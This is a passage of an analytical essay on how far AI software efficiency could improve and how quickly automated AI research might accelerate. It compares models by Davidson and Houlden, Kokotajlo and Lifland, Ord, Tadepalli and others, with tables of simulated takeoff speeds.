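Forethought's midpoint of 12 OOMs has very different implications under the two readings. The downward reading starts from a training run of 1e29 FLOP and implies that 1e17 FLOP would be enough to train an AI that matches top human experts. One Nvidia H100 can do that much computation in under two minutes. The upward reading implies that the best possible software would get as much from 1e29 FLOP as the first such AI's software would get from 1e41. Nobody knows what a system like that could do, but this reading doesn't require that 1e17 FLOP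 be enough to train an expert-level AI.

The downward limit matters more for running many copies of a model, which depends on the computation needed to run the model rather than to train it. Suppose engineers make a network ten times smaller and train it on a tenth of the data without any loss of ability. Training then takes a hundredth of the computation, but running each copy takes a tenth. Other improvements reduce both equally. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect a fourfold gain in training efficiency to reduce the computation needed to run a model by a factor of two to four.

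Developers can use some of an upward gain to run more copies, but the total amount of thinking rises by less than the gain. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and with significantly greater ability. The total amount of thinking would rise 4,000-fold, or 3.6 OOMs, and the rest of the gain would go into making each copy more capable. Forecasters therefore can't assume all 6 to 16 OOMs when predicting enormous numbers of human-level workers, but they have more reason to do so when predicting systems far more capable than people.

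Researchers usually measure past progress downward, by fixing a level of performance and asking how much less computation it now takes. Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and they don't know of a much larger gain over any period. They saw this as a reason to doubt that 10 OOMs were available. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on the paper, pointed out that downward gains are weak evidence about upward limits. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument and proposed measuring upward progress directly, by training the best model possible today with the computation used for GPT-2 and estimating how much computation 2019 methods would have needed to match it. He knew of no such data.

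### Objections to the range

Another commenter objected that the paper contains no evidence about where the limits are, "not even informal argument". For example, the paper gives better learning rules a gain of 3-fold to 30-fold, and the commenter asked why the figure could not be 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since the known laws of physics hardly restrict it. The commenter worried that readers would see precise inputs in a simulation and assume they were better supported than they were.

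Davidson conceded much of this. He said the entry for learning rules stood for "all other possible improvements" and was especially ungrounded. He had asked various people how training might improve on the brain and to guess how large the gains would be, then asked others to review the answers. He accepted that the uncertainty was wider than the paper's range, and thought another week of research and interviews could substantially improve the estimate. The paper now warns that some of the factors could plausibly exceed their upper figures.

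He did not accept that the list was uninformative. Readers can check the reasoning behind some entries, such as those for relevance and human variation. The interviews could also have turned up no large improvements, but they turned up several, which made him take a very large intelligence explosion more seriously. These points reasonably support the claim that there is some room for improvement beyond the brain. They support the top of the range much less, because a list of plausible gains can't rule out bigger ones.

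Finnveden also thought the top of the range was too low. He noticed that the upper figures multiplied to 14 OOMs, not the 12 the paper then gave. Davidson corrected the product but left the final limit at 10. Finnveden did not find 14 so extreme as a limit on what any technology could ever achieve, since the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, and that the brain still does more computation per joule than the best chips. The transistor is therefore a better precedent for AI catching up with the brain than for AI far surpassing it. Davidson also reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 OOMs beyond the brain, which seemed too high to him, and found that it mainly made the most extreme outcomes more likely.

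Cannell would move the range in the other direction. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he wrote that the brain is reasonably efficient in software as well as hardware, but called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative". He relies partly on his past predictions, including that one general learning method would succeed and keep improving with scale. Those predictions came true, but they were about which kind of method works and don't show how much computation the best version needs.

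If Cannell is right that evolution found a nearly optimal learning algorithm, the three factors for the brain's design no longer apply. Neither does the factor for more data per connection, because Cannell finds that a lifetime of experience just about fills the brain's storage. The remaining factors (relevance, quality and coordination) multiply to between 27 and 30,000, or 1.5 to 4.5 OOMs. This is not far from the few OOMs of software headroom that Cannell allows for, so he disagrees with Davidson and Houlden mostly about the upper half of their range.

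### Supposed limits that fell in 2026

Cannell doubts that a much better method than neural networks remains to be found, mainly because evolution and human researchers both converged on them. In 2026, AI systems tested similar reasoning on mathematical problems where researchers had spent decades on one method and come to think that it could not be beaten.

The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is one example. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about n log n steps for n samples. The best known method for multiplying two n-digit numbers also took about n log n steps, which the mathematician David Harvey (2026) writes was "widely believed to be optimal" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. In October, OpenAI's model found faster methods for both. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that they replace log n with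 roughly log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For a signal with a trillion samples, that saves less than one step in a trillion.

A larger improvement followed in November, when OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform takes about n times the square root of log n operations, and that no method of the standard kind can do better. For a million samples, log n is roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5. The saving is therefore at most four- or fivefold, as Maier (2026) calculates in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. In practice there may be no saving, because the proof counts only arithmetic, while real programs spend much of their time moving data.

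OpenAI's model also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many proofs that other problems are hard depend on this assumption. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Computer scientists call algorithms "galactic" if they are faster only on inputs too large to exist. Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes in *What AI math is like* that most, but not all, recent AI discoveries about algorithms appear to be of this kind.

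These results count against treating long agreement among researchers as proof of a limit. They also suggest that the agreed method can be close to the best in practice, since after sixty years of work on the Fourier transform, less than a tenfold gain remained at ordinary sizes. But learning algorithms are much less settled. The transformer dates only from 2017, and its estimated advantage over the earlier design was 352-fold at 2023 training budgets. Agreement on neural networks is therefore weaker evidence that little room for improvement remains than agreement on the standard Fourier method was.

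Matrix multiplication is the case closest to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. The ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. Theorists had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 2.25 and proved that none can go lower. The proof also gives a minimum of n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions for each size. For tables with 10,000 rows, this minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method.

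No exact method can therefore reduce the number of multiplications at that size by more than 2,000-fold, or 3.3 OOMs. Maier does not expect the new method to change practical computing. The 2,000-fold limit does not cap AI, because it applies only to exact products of arbitrary tables. A network can avoid it by approximating the products or by computing fewer of them, as mixture-of-experts models already do.

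## How a given amount of headroom translates into speed

Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software has 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of headroom. To see how quickly AI could use it up, they simulated a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI, until software reaches its ceiling. The simulation holds the stock of chips fixed. In it, headroom has a huge effect on speed if returns to research are high, but almost no effect if they are low.

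### The rule for each doubling

The simulation starts from an equation that economists use for technological progress:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

S is the level of software and dS/dt is how fast it improves. R is the research input, which combines mental labor (L) with computing power for experiments (C). The constants a, b and c set the starting speed. AI does all the research, so L grows in proportion to S, while C stays the same.

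Davidson and Houlden's median estimates are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. With these values, one doubling of software changes its growth rate as follows:

1. Better software provides twice as much research labor.
2. Experiments still have to share the same computers, so the research input rises only 1.41-fold (2^0.5).
3. Researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way, so the growth rate rises only 1.23-fold (1.41^0.6).
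4. The easiest improvements are now gone, which divides the growth rate by 1.19 (2^0.25).

Overall, software grows about 3.5% faster than before, so the next doubling takes 3.4% less time. The general rule is:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is λα, or 0.3, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of researchers suddenly doubles. The returns to software research, r, are λα ÷ β, or 1.2, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. At r = 2.4 each doubling takes 11% less time, and at r = 0.6 it takes 15% more.

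If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good on a particular date. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering r by the same amount after every doubling, so it reaches zero at the ceiling, N doublings away. Progress therefore speeds up until r falls to 1, then slows down.

### How many doublings fit under the ceiling

An OOM is normally 3.3 doublings, but the simulation counts software as having doubled when the improvement is as valuable as doubling the number of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled in this sense every three months, twice as often as training efficiency has, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers.

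They measure results in years of progress, where one year is what better software and more computing power together achieved in a typical recent year, about a tenfold rise in effective compute. They attribute half of that progress to software, so four doublings of software equal half a year of progress, and a full year from software alone takes eight. A ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs away is 6 to 16 years of progress away, which makes N between 48 and 128, with a midpoint of 88.

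At 3.3 doublings per OOM, N would be between 20 and 53, and the simulation could never produce ten years of progress, which takes 80 doublings. In fact, it does so in almost a fifth of its runs.

### What the simulation found

Each run of the simulation draws its four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial boost to the speed of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
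| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of adding researchers in parallel (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial boost is the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster. That is 900 times as much labor, but under their equation the boost is only 15-fold. Surveys of AI researchers imply boosts of 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8-fold, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

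In 57% of runs, software alone delivers at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it delivers at least ten. The chances of the same gains within four months are 41% and 12%, respectively. Three years is the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, so the headline results for one year are about 60% and 20%.

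### From headroom to peak speed

Davidson and Houlden do not give a formula for how much progress accelerates after the initial boost, but their rules imply one. Each doubling of software makes the pace double p(1 − 1/r) times. This continues while r falls evenly from its starting value to 1, which takes N(1 − 1/r) doublings. Adding up the gains along the way gives, approximately:

peak speed ÷ speed just after the initial boost = 2^((pN/r)(r − 1 − ln r))

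In this formula, r is the starting value and must be above 1. If r is 2.4, p is 0.3 and the ceiling is 88 doublings away, progress speeds up for the first 51 doublings. The exponent is then 5.8, so software progress peaks at about 55 times its speed just after the initial boost. The table gives the same calculation for other values, with p still at 0.3.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 OOMs away (N = 48) | 11 OOMs away (N = 88) | 16 OOMs away (N = 128) |
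|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | no acceleration | no acceleration | no acceleration |
| 1.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1.7 | 3-fold | 6-fold | 14-fold |
| 2.4 | 9-fold | 55-fold | 340-fold |
| 3.6 | 39-fold | 820-fold | 17,000-fold |

Ten extra OOMs of headroom hardly change the peak speed when r is at its median value of 1.2, but they raise it more than 400-fold when r is 3.6. When r is only slightly above 1, r − 1 − ln r is roughly (r − 1)²/2, which is only about 0.02 at r = 1.2, so the peak speed rises little even when N is large. When r is below 1, progress slows down, and more headroom only makes it slow a little more gently. About 40% of Davidson and Houlden's range for r lies below 1, so in that share of the runs no amount of headroom would produce acceleration.

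The largest numbers in the table are not realistic because they leave out the time needed to train each new model. At 17,000 times the initial speed, software would double about once a minute. Such speeds would also last only very briefly, so they are a poor guide to how far AI would get in a year.

The next table therefore shows how many years of progress software would make in the first year. It uses the same rules, with an eightfold initial boost and p set to 0.3. The figures are rounded.

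| Starting r | Ceiling 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs away | 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 2.4 | 6 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 3.6 | 6 years | 11 years | 16 years |

With every input at its median, software makes a little over four years of progress in the first year. An eightfold initial boost with no acceleration would give exactly four, so the median result comes almost entirely from that boost. Raising the boost from 2-fold to 32-fold increases the first year's progress from about 1 year to about 6.5 years, a much bigger effect than changing the ceiling.

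In the bottom two rows, software uses up nearly all of its headroom within the year, so the distance to the ceiling determines how far AI gets. This is why Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in one year would require about 30 OOMs of headroom, unless AI found a radically different way to improve. When Davidson reran the simulation with a more distant ceiling, it mainly made the most extreme outcomes more likely, because only runs in which r is well above 1 get far enough to use the additional room.

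### How headroom also changes the returns

The tables treat r and the ceiling as independent, but Davidson and Houlden used the ceiling to estimate r. They started from Epoch AI's finding that in image recognition, each doubling of the number of researchers came with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They then made five adjustments:

- They doubled r to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable.
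- They raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run.
- They lowered it to 3, because computing power for experiments would no longer grow.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because some past improvements depended on ever larger computers.
- They lowered it to 1.2, because software will be closer to its ceiling by the time AI automates the research.

For the last adjustment, they assumed the ceiling is 10 OOMs away. If r falls evenly from 1.7 to zero over that distance, it loses 0.17 per OOM. They expected about 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5.

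The same adjustment gives a different r when the ceiling changes. The table shows the adjusted r for ceilings 5 and 20 OOMs away, and the peak speed that the formula gives for the headroom remaining after the first 3 OOMs.

| Distance to the ceiling now | r when AI automates the research | Headroom left by then | Peak speed relative to the initial boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOMs | 0.7 | 2 OOMs | no acceleration |
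| 10 OOMs | 1.2 | 7 OOMs | 1.2-fold |
| 20 OOMs | 1.45 | 17 OOMs | 4.5-fold |

If r stayed at 1.2, moving the ceiling from 10 to 20 OOMs away would raise the peak only from 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold. Most of the increase to 4.5-fold comes from the higher r. Progress speeds up only if the ceiling is now more than about 7.3 OOMs away, since otherwise r falls below 1 before AI takes over the research.

The simulation leaves out this connection because it draws r and the ceiling separately, so some runs combine a nearby ceiling with very high returns or a distant ceiling with very low ones. The simulation therefore probably understates how much its results depend on headroom. The adjustment to r also doesn't quite match the rest of the simulation. It assumes 10 OOMs of headroom before those 3 OOMs of progress, but the simulation has a median of 11 left afterwards, which implies 14 at the start. Using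 14 would make r about 1.3.

One variant of the simulation changes both inputs. It starts before AI has fully automated research and lets the boost build up over five years, while computing power is still growing. Because software is less advanced at the start, Davidson and Houlden add 3 OOMs to the headroom and use a median r of 1.7. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rises from about 18% to 32%, which they think is probably due to the more favorable inputs. The chance of three years of progress within one year hardly changes, at 59%, because the initial boost is often enough to produce it.

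### Why the shape of the slowdown matters

Nobody has measured how the returns to research change as software approaches its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume an even decline for simplicity, and write that this could "easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might stay close to their present level until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling. They might also fall much sooner, perhaps because large improvements require enormous experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run.

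Suppose r stays at 1.2 until the last OOM, the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, and the other inputs are at their medians. Each doubling then takes 3.4% less time than the one before, for 80 doublings in a row. Software makes ten years of progress in about ten months and ends up improving 16 times as fast as just after the initial boost. If r instead declines evenly, software makes about four years of progress in the first year, and its rate of improvement peaks at only 1.3 times the rate just after the boost.

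If r instead fell twice as fast, software would improve much as if the ceiling were half as far away. Progress would begin to slow after 7 doublings, or less than one OOM, and the remaining headroom would not speed it up.

The assumption about the decline can therefore matter more than the distance to the ceiling. At r = 1.2, moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs away adds about two years' worth of progress to the first year, while delaying the decline adds about six. AI's past rate of progress is little help in choosing between the two shapes of decline or in locating the ceiling.

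### How earlier models set a ceiling

Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff also covers the years before AI can do all the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report in *Takeoff Forecast* that the model's default ceiling allows software to become 1e12 times (12 OOMs) more efficient than today's. Davidson did not design the main model to predict what happens after full automation. In a separate part of the work, Davidson estimated a 65% chance that software progress would then accelerate on its own, with a median gain of 2 to 3 OOMs if it did. The 2025 simulation models that stage more carefully.

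GATE, a model that Epoch AI derived from Davidson's, has a default ceiling of 10,000-fold, or 4 OOMs, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. GATE also makes the amount of research depend on investment, so more efficient software does not directly improve research. This choice would slow takeoff even if the ceiling were higher.

Ege Erdil and Barnett are skeptical for a different reason. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 and would soon fall below it, so self-improvement would make software less than ten times more efficient before it slowed down. If they are right, takeoff speed depends little on whether the ceiling is 4 or 12 OOMs away.

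### The forecast behind AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast*, which explains the takeoff in *AI 2027*, has no ceiling on software efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the takeoff into steps and estimated how long human researchers would need for each without AI's help. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work and ran a simulation to get the calendar time.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI at the start | Median calendar time |
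|---|---|---|---|
| From an AI that matches the best coders to one that matches the best AI researchers | 4 years, or none if one AI does both | 5-fold | 0.3 years |
| From there to an AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 years | 25-fold | 0.3 years |
| From there to an AI vastly better than people at every mental task | 95 years | 250-fold | 0.16 years |

The middle column shows the steps getting harder: each of the last two would take people about five times as long as the one before. AI's speed-up rises fivefold and then tenfold over those two steps, so the calendar time does not increase. The method can produce a slowdown if the steps become hard enough. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human work.

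Kokotajlo and Lifland based the 19 years on a comparison with an earlier stretch of progress. They assumed that about 10 years of research would produce an AI equal to a typical researcher at a leading company, and that 5 more would produce one equal to the best. Those 5 years increase the total effort by half, or 0.58 doublings. They estimated from surveys that the second AI would be worth about five times as much as the first, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4.

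That is above the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. If the second stretch took 10 years instead of 5, r would be only 2.3, so the estimate depends heavily on one guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a high value by arguing that new algorithms can give AI abilities that older ones would not reach with any realistic amount of computation. They think Davidson's doubling of r for greater capability is too small a correction for this.

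They agree that the speed-up from AI must level off somewhere, but they put little effort into estimating where. In their scenario it reaches a millionfold by 2035, and they write that the story would be much the same if it stopped at a thousandfold. They base their argument for a high limit on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In a survey of eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer implied that a company staffed entirely by people with the best research taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by people with typical taste.

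Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that this skill levels off among the best people, and they estimate that AI could become at least 1,000 times better at it than top humans. The survey supports the first claim more than the second, because large differences among people suggest that the best are not at a limit but don't establish whether the limit is 10 or 1,000 times their level.

### The AI Futures Model

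The same group replaced this method in December 2025 with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates coding and research taste separately and allows computing power to grow. Lifland explains the main calculation in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). It uses two quantities:

- **m** is how many OOMs of extra research effort AI provides, through better taste, when software becomes one OOM more efficient.
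- **β** is how many OOMs the accumulated research effort must grow to make software one OOM more efficient.

Better taste alone makes progress accelerate if m is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden's simulation has the same condition, with r in place of m ÷ β. The two groups base their numbers on different evidence. Davidson and Houlden looked mainly at how much efficiency past research had produced. The AI Futures team estimates m from how widely taste varies among researchers and how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other fields, and sets β so that the model reproduces the history of AI progress since the 2010s.

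Headroom in this model is mostly room for better judgment about research, or "taste". Lifland expects an unlimited supply of coders to be limited by the shortage of computing power for experiments, whereas an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each experiment. He accepts that taste also has a limit, and in the model's last stage AI levels off at what AI Futures Project calls "the limits of intelligence". A team could therefore be right that training efficiency has 16 OOMs of headroom and still overestimate takeoff speed, if taste reaches its limit much earlier.

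The model's results range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until developers add more computing power. With Lifland's inputs, AI has a 26% chance of going from automating all coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% to account for things the model leaves out, such as AI speeding up the design and production of chips. Kokotajlo thinks the model is the best one of an intelligence explosion so far, but he trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on when AI will automate coding.

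In a later update from AI Futures Project, the model simulates the training of each leading system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But after seeing new tests of AI's research taste, Lifland raised the estimated gap between typical and top researchers from 3.7-fold to 4-fold, and the speed at which AI crosses it from 2.1 to 2.3. These two increases raise m by about 16%. If m had been just below β, that would be enough to turn a slowdown into an acceleration, even with the same ceiling.

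### Headroom used before full automation

Some of the headroom will be used up before AI fully automates AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with deliberately cautious assumptions. The model leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, yet in most of its simulations AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times (3 to 7 OOMs) more efficient by 2035. In the median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032.

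Gains in the upper half of that range would exceed GATE's default ceiling of 4 OOMs, but would use up little more than half of the 12 OOMs in Davidson's 2023 model. They would also make a later software-only acceleration less likely because, under Davidson and Houlden's rule, r falls as software improves, whether people or machines make the improvements. If r is 1.7 today and the ceiling is 12 OOMs away, r drops below 1 after about 5 OOMs of progress. If AI took over the research after that point, progress would still get an initial boost but would then slow, even with 7 OOMs of headroom left.

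## What could slow progress before any ceiling is reached

Software could have 16 orders of magnitude of headroom and still improve slowly if something else holds it back first. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss four obstacles: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some research tasks resist automation, and some steps, such as training a large model, take a long time. The group, which includes Davidson and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks software alone could cause an intelligence explosion but describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

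They illustrate how fast progress could become if only the first obstacle mattered. They assume that r, the returns to software research, is about 1.4 and that training efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings (2.7 OOMs), which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

The result depends on an estimate that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume instead that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With their median penalty for duplication and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years and use up six orders of magnitude of headroom.

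Training time could also slow progress. The ninth doubling in the faster calculation takes only two weeks, while a leading company's training run can take three months or more. To keep that pace, each run would have to deliver at least six doublings, or runs would have to become much shorter.

### How long each cycle takes

Ord argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect the generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI to the better one it helps build. Models like Davidson and Houlden's treat improvement as continuous, so if r stays above 1, ability rises towards a vertical asymptote, the date at which it would become infinite. Ord doesn't expect a real AI's ability to become infinite, but he uses the asymptote to work out what drives the fastest kinds of growth.

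If every cycle takes the same time, there can be no asymptote, because only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs only if ability grows without limit and cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the cycles shorten fast enough, even a small, slowly diminishing gain from each one can produce an asymptote.

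Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that run on the computers they improve. When the computers become twice as fast, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. The table, in which each cycle doubles efficiency, compares this case with cycles of fixed length and with cycles that stop shrinking at three months.

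| Length of each cycle | Time for 3 OOMs (10 cycles) | Time for 10 OOMs (33 cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Always two years | 20 years | 66 years |
| Halves every time | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
| Halves until it reaches three months | 5.25 years | 11 years |

In the second row, the extra 7 OOMs take almost no time. With a three-month floor on doubling time, they take almost six years, because the speed stops rising and each doubling adds another three months. Headroom then determines how long the fast growth lasts, but not its top speed.

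A floor on cycle time doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, however. If each three-month cycle made software ten times as efficient, rather than twice as efficient, 10 orders of magnitude of improvement would take two and a half years even with no further acceleration. Ord also points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, since the world would see a decade of progress every year.

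Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of AI improvement must take. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools contribute only a small part of the model's capability, so the gains should soon run out. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could shorten the cycle by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by using more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. A tenfold gain in training efficiency could cut a 90-day run to nine days, but only if the developer accepted a model no more capable than the old one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far these methods could go.

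### Fast growth that levels off

If cycles reach a minimum length and each one improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential at a much higher rate than today's. Ord describes how such an explosion might develop:

- **Phase 0:** human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more of the research and shortens the cycle, so the growth rate climbs.
- **Phase 2:** AI does all the research, and the cycle can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
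- **Phase 3:** AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

A model of accelerating growth could describe Phase 1 well and still predict Phase 2 badly. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on what happens at levels of ability that AI has not yet reached.

The ceiling in Phase 3 need not be the best software that physics allows. Ord lists six possible ceilings:

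- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world, and it can't predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than another kind of program with the same computing power.
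- **Training data.** Some skills depend on information that nobody has written down or could collect in time.
- **The starting point.** The first AI to improve itself may have weaknesses that stop the process early.

Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 OOMs measures the distance to the best possible software. An explosion that never moved beyond neural networks, or that ran short of data, could level off well before reaching that limit. The data limit looks especially important because it affects more than half of the improvement they think is possible beyond the brain. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

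### Capability and efficiency

Standard models of research assume that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli, writing about tasks that resist automation, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. More copies of a mediocre AI might likewise fail to replace a brilliant researcher.

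His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks, so the total amount of AI labor does not grow. An explosion requires each to improve quickly enough, however fast the other improves.

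Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of progress. This return works like r and must be above 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, he combines two inputs, the 3.2-fold yearly fall in the computation needed to run models and estimates of slower progress in training, to get growth of 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency grew only slightly faster than the effort behind it.

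The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people.

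| | Estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli runs simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence, and both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. In 37% of simulations only the return on efficiency is too low, and in 7% only the return on capability is too low.

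Chan and colleagues estimate that time horizons have grown faster since 2024, doubling about every three months, which would raise the return on capability to about 5. Efficiency would still be the main constraint. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

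The model assumes that each percentage improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by the same percentage, with no ceiling. It therefore tests whether the return is high enough for progress to accelerate, not how far progress could go. Adding a ceiling makes a large difference when the return starts at only 1.07. If the return fell evenly to zero at a ceiling 10 OOMs away, as r does in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, it would drop below 1 after less than 0.7 OOMs, and progress would stop accelerating. If it started at 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's range, progress could accelerate for 6 OOMs.

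If Tadepalli is right, headroom in the computation needed to run AI matters more than headroom in training. Training with less computation would not be enough if trained AI systems were already close to the least computation they could use for research. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion that passes both tests.

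### Testing the loop directly

Another test for an explosion is how much a better AI helps to build the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. It estimates that software has to become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point, and assumes that a given percentage rise in research productivity eventually produces the same percentage rise in efficiency. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

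Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. One point of progress would then lead to only about 0.6 points more, those to less than 0.4, and so on until the effect died out. The estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. It has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon, though they do not think one has begun yet.

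They also expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computation. If AI makes one step a million times more efficient but can't improve the other, training still needs about half the original computation. A spurt can also end because one component has little room to improve. A program that already runs a chip at 50% of its top speed can become at most twice as fast.

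Software might have 10 orders of magnitude of headroom overall, but an AI that was good only at speeding up existing programs could use very little of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of networks. The transformer brought most of the measured progress of the past decade, so slow progress on new designs could be a serious limit.

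### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and each test would use some of its chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far better thinking can replace such experiments, using the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If this elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the supply of computing power limits the speed of progress however many researchers there are.

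They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu tested this in two ways and got opposite results:

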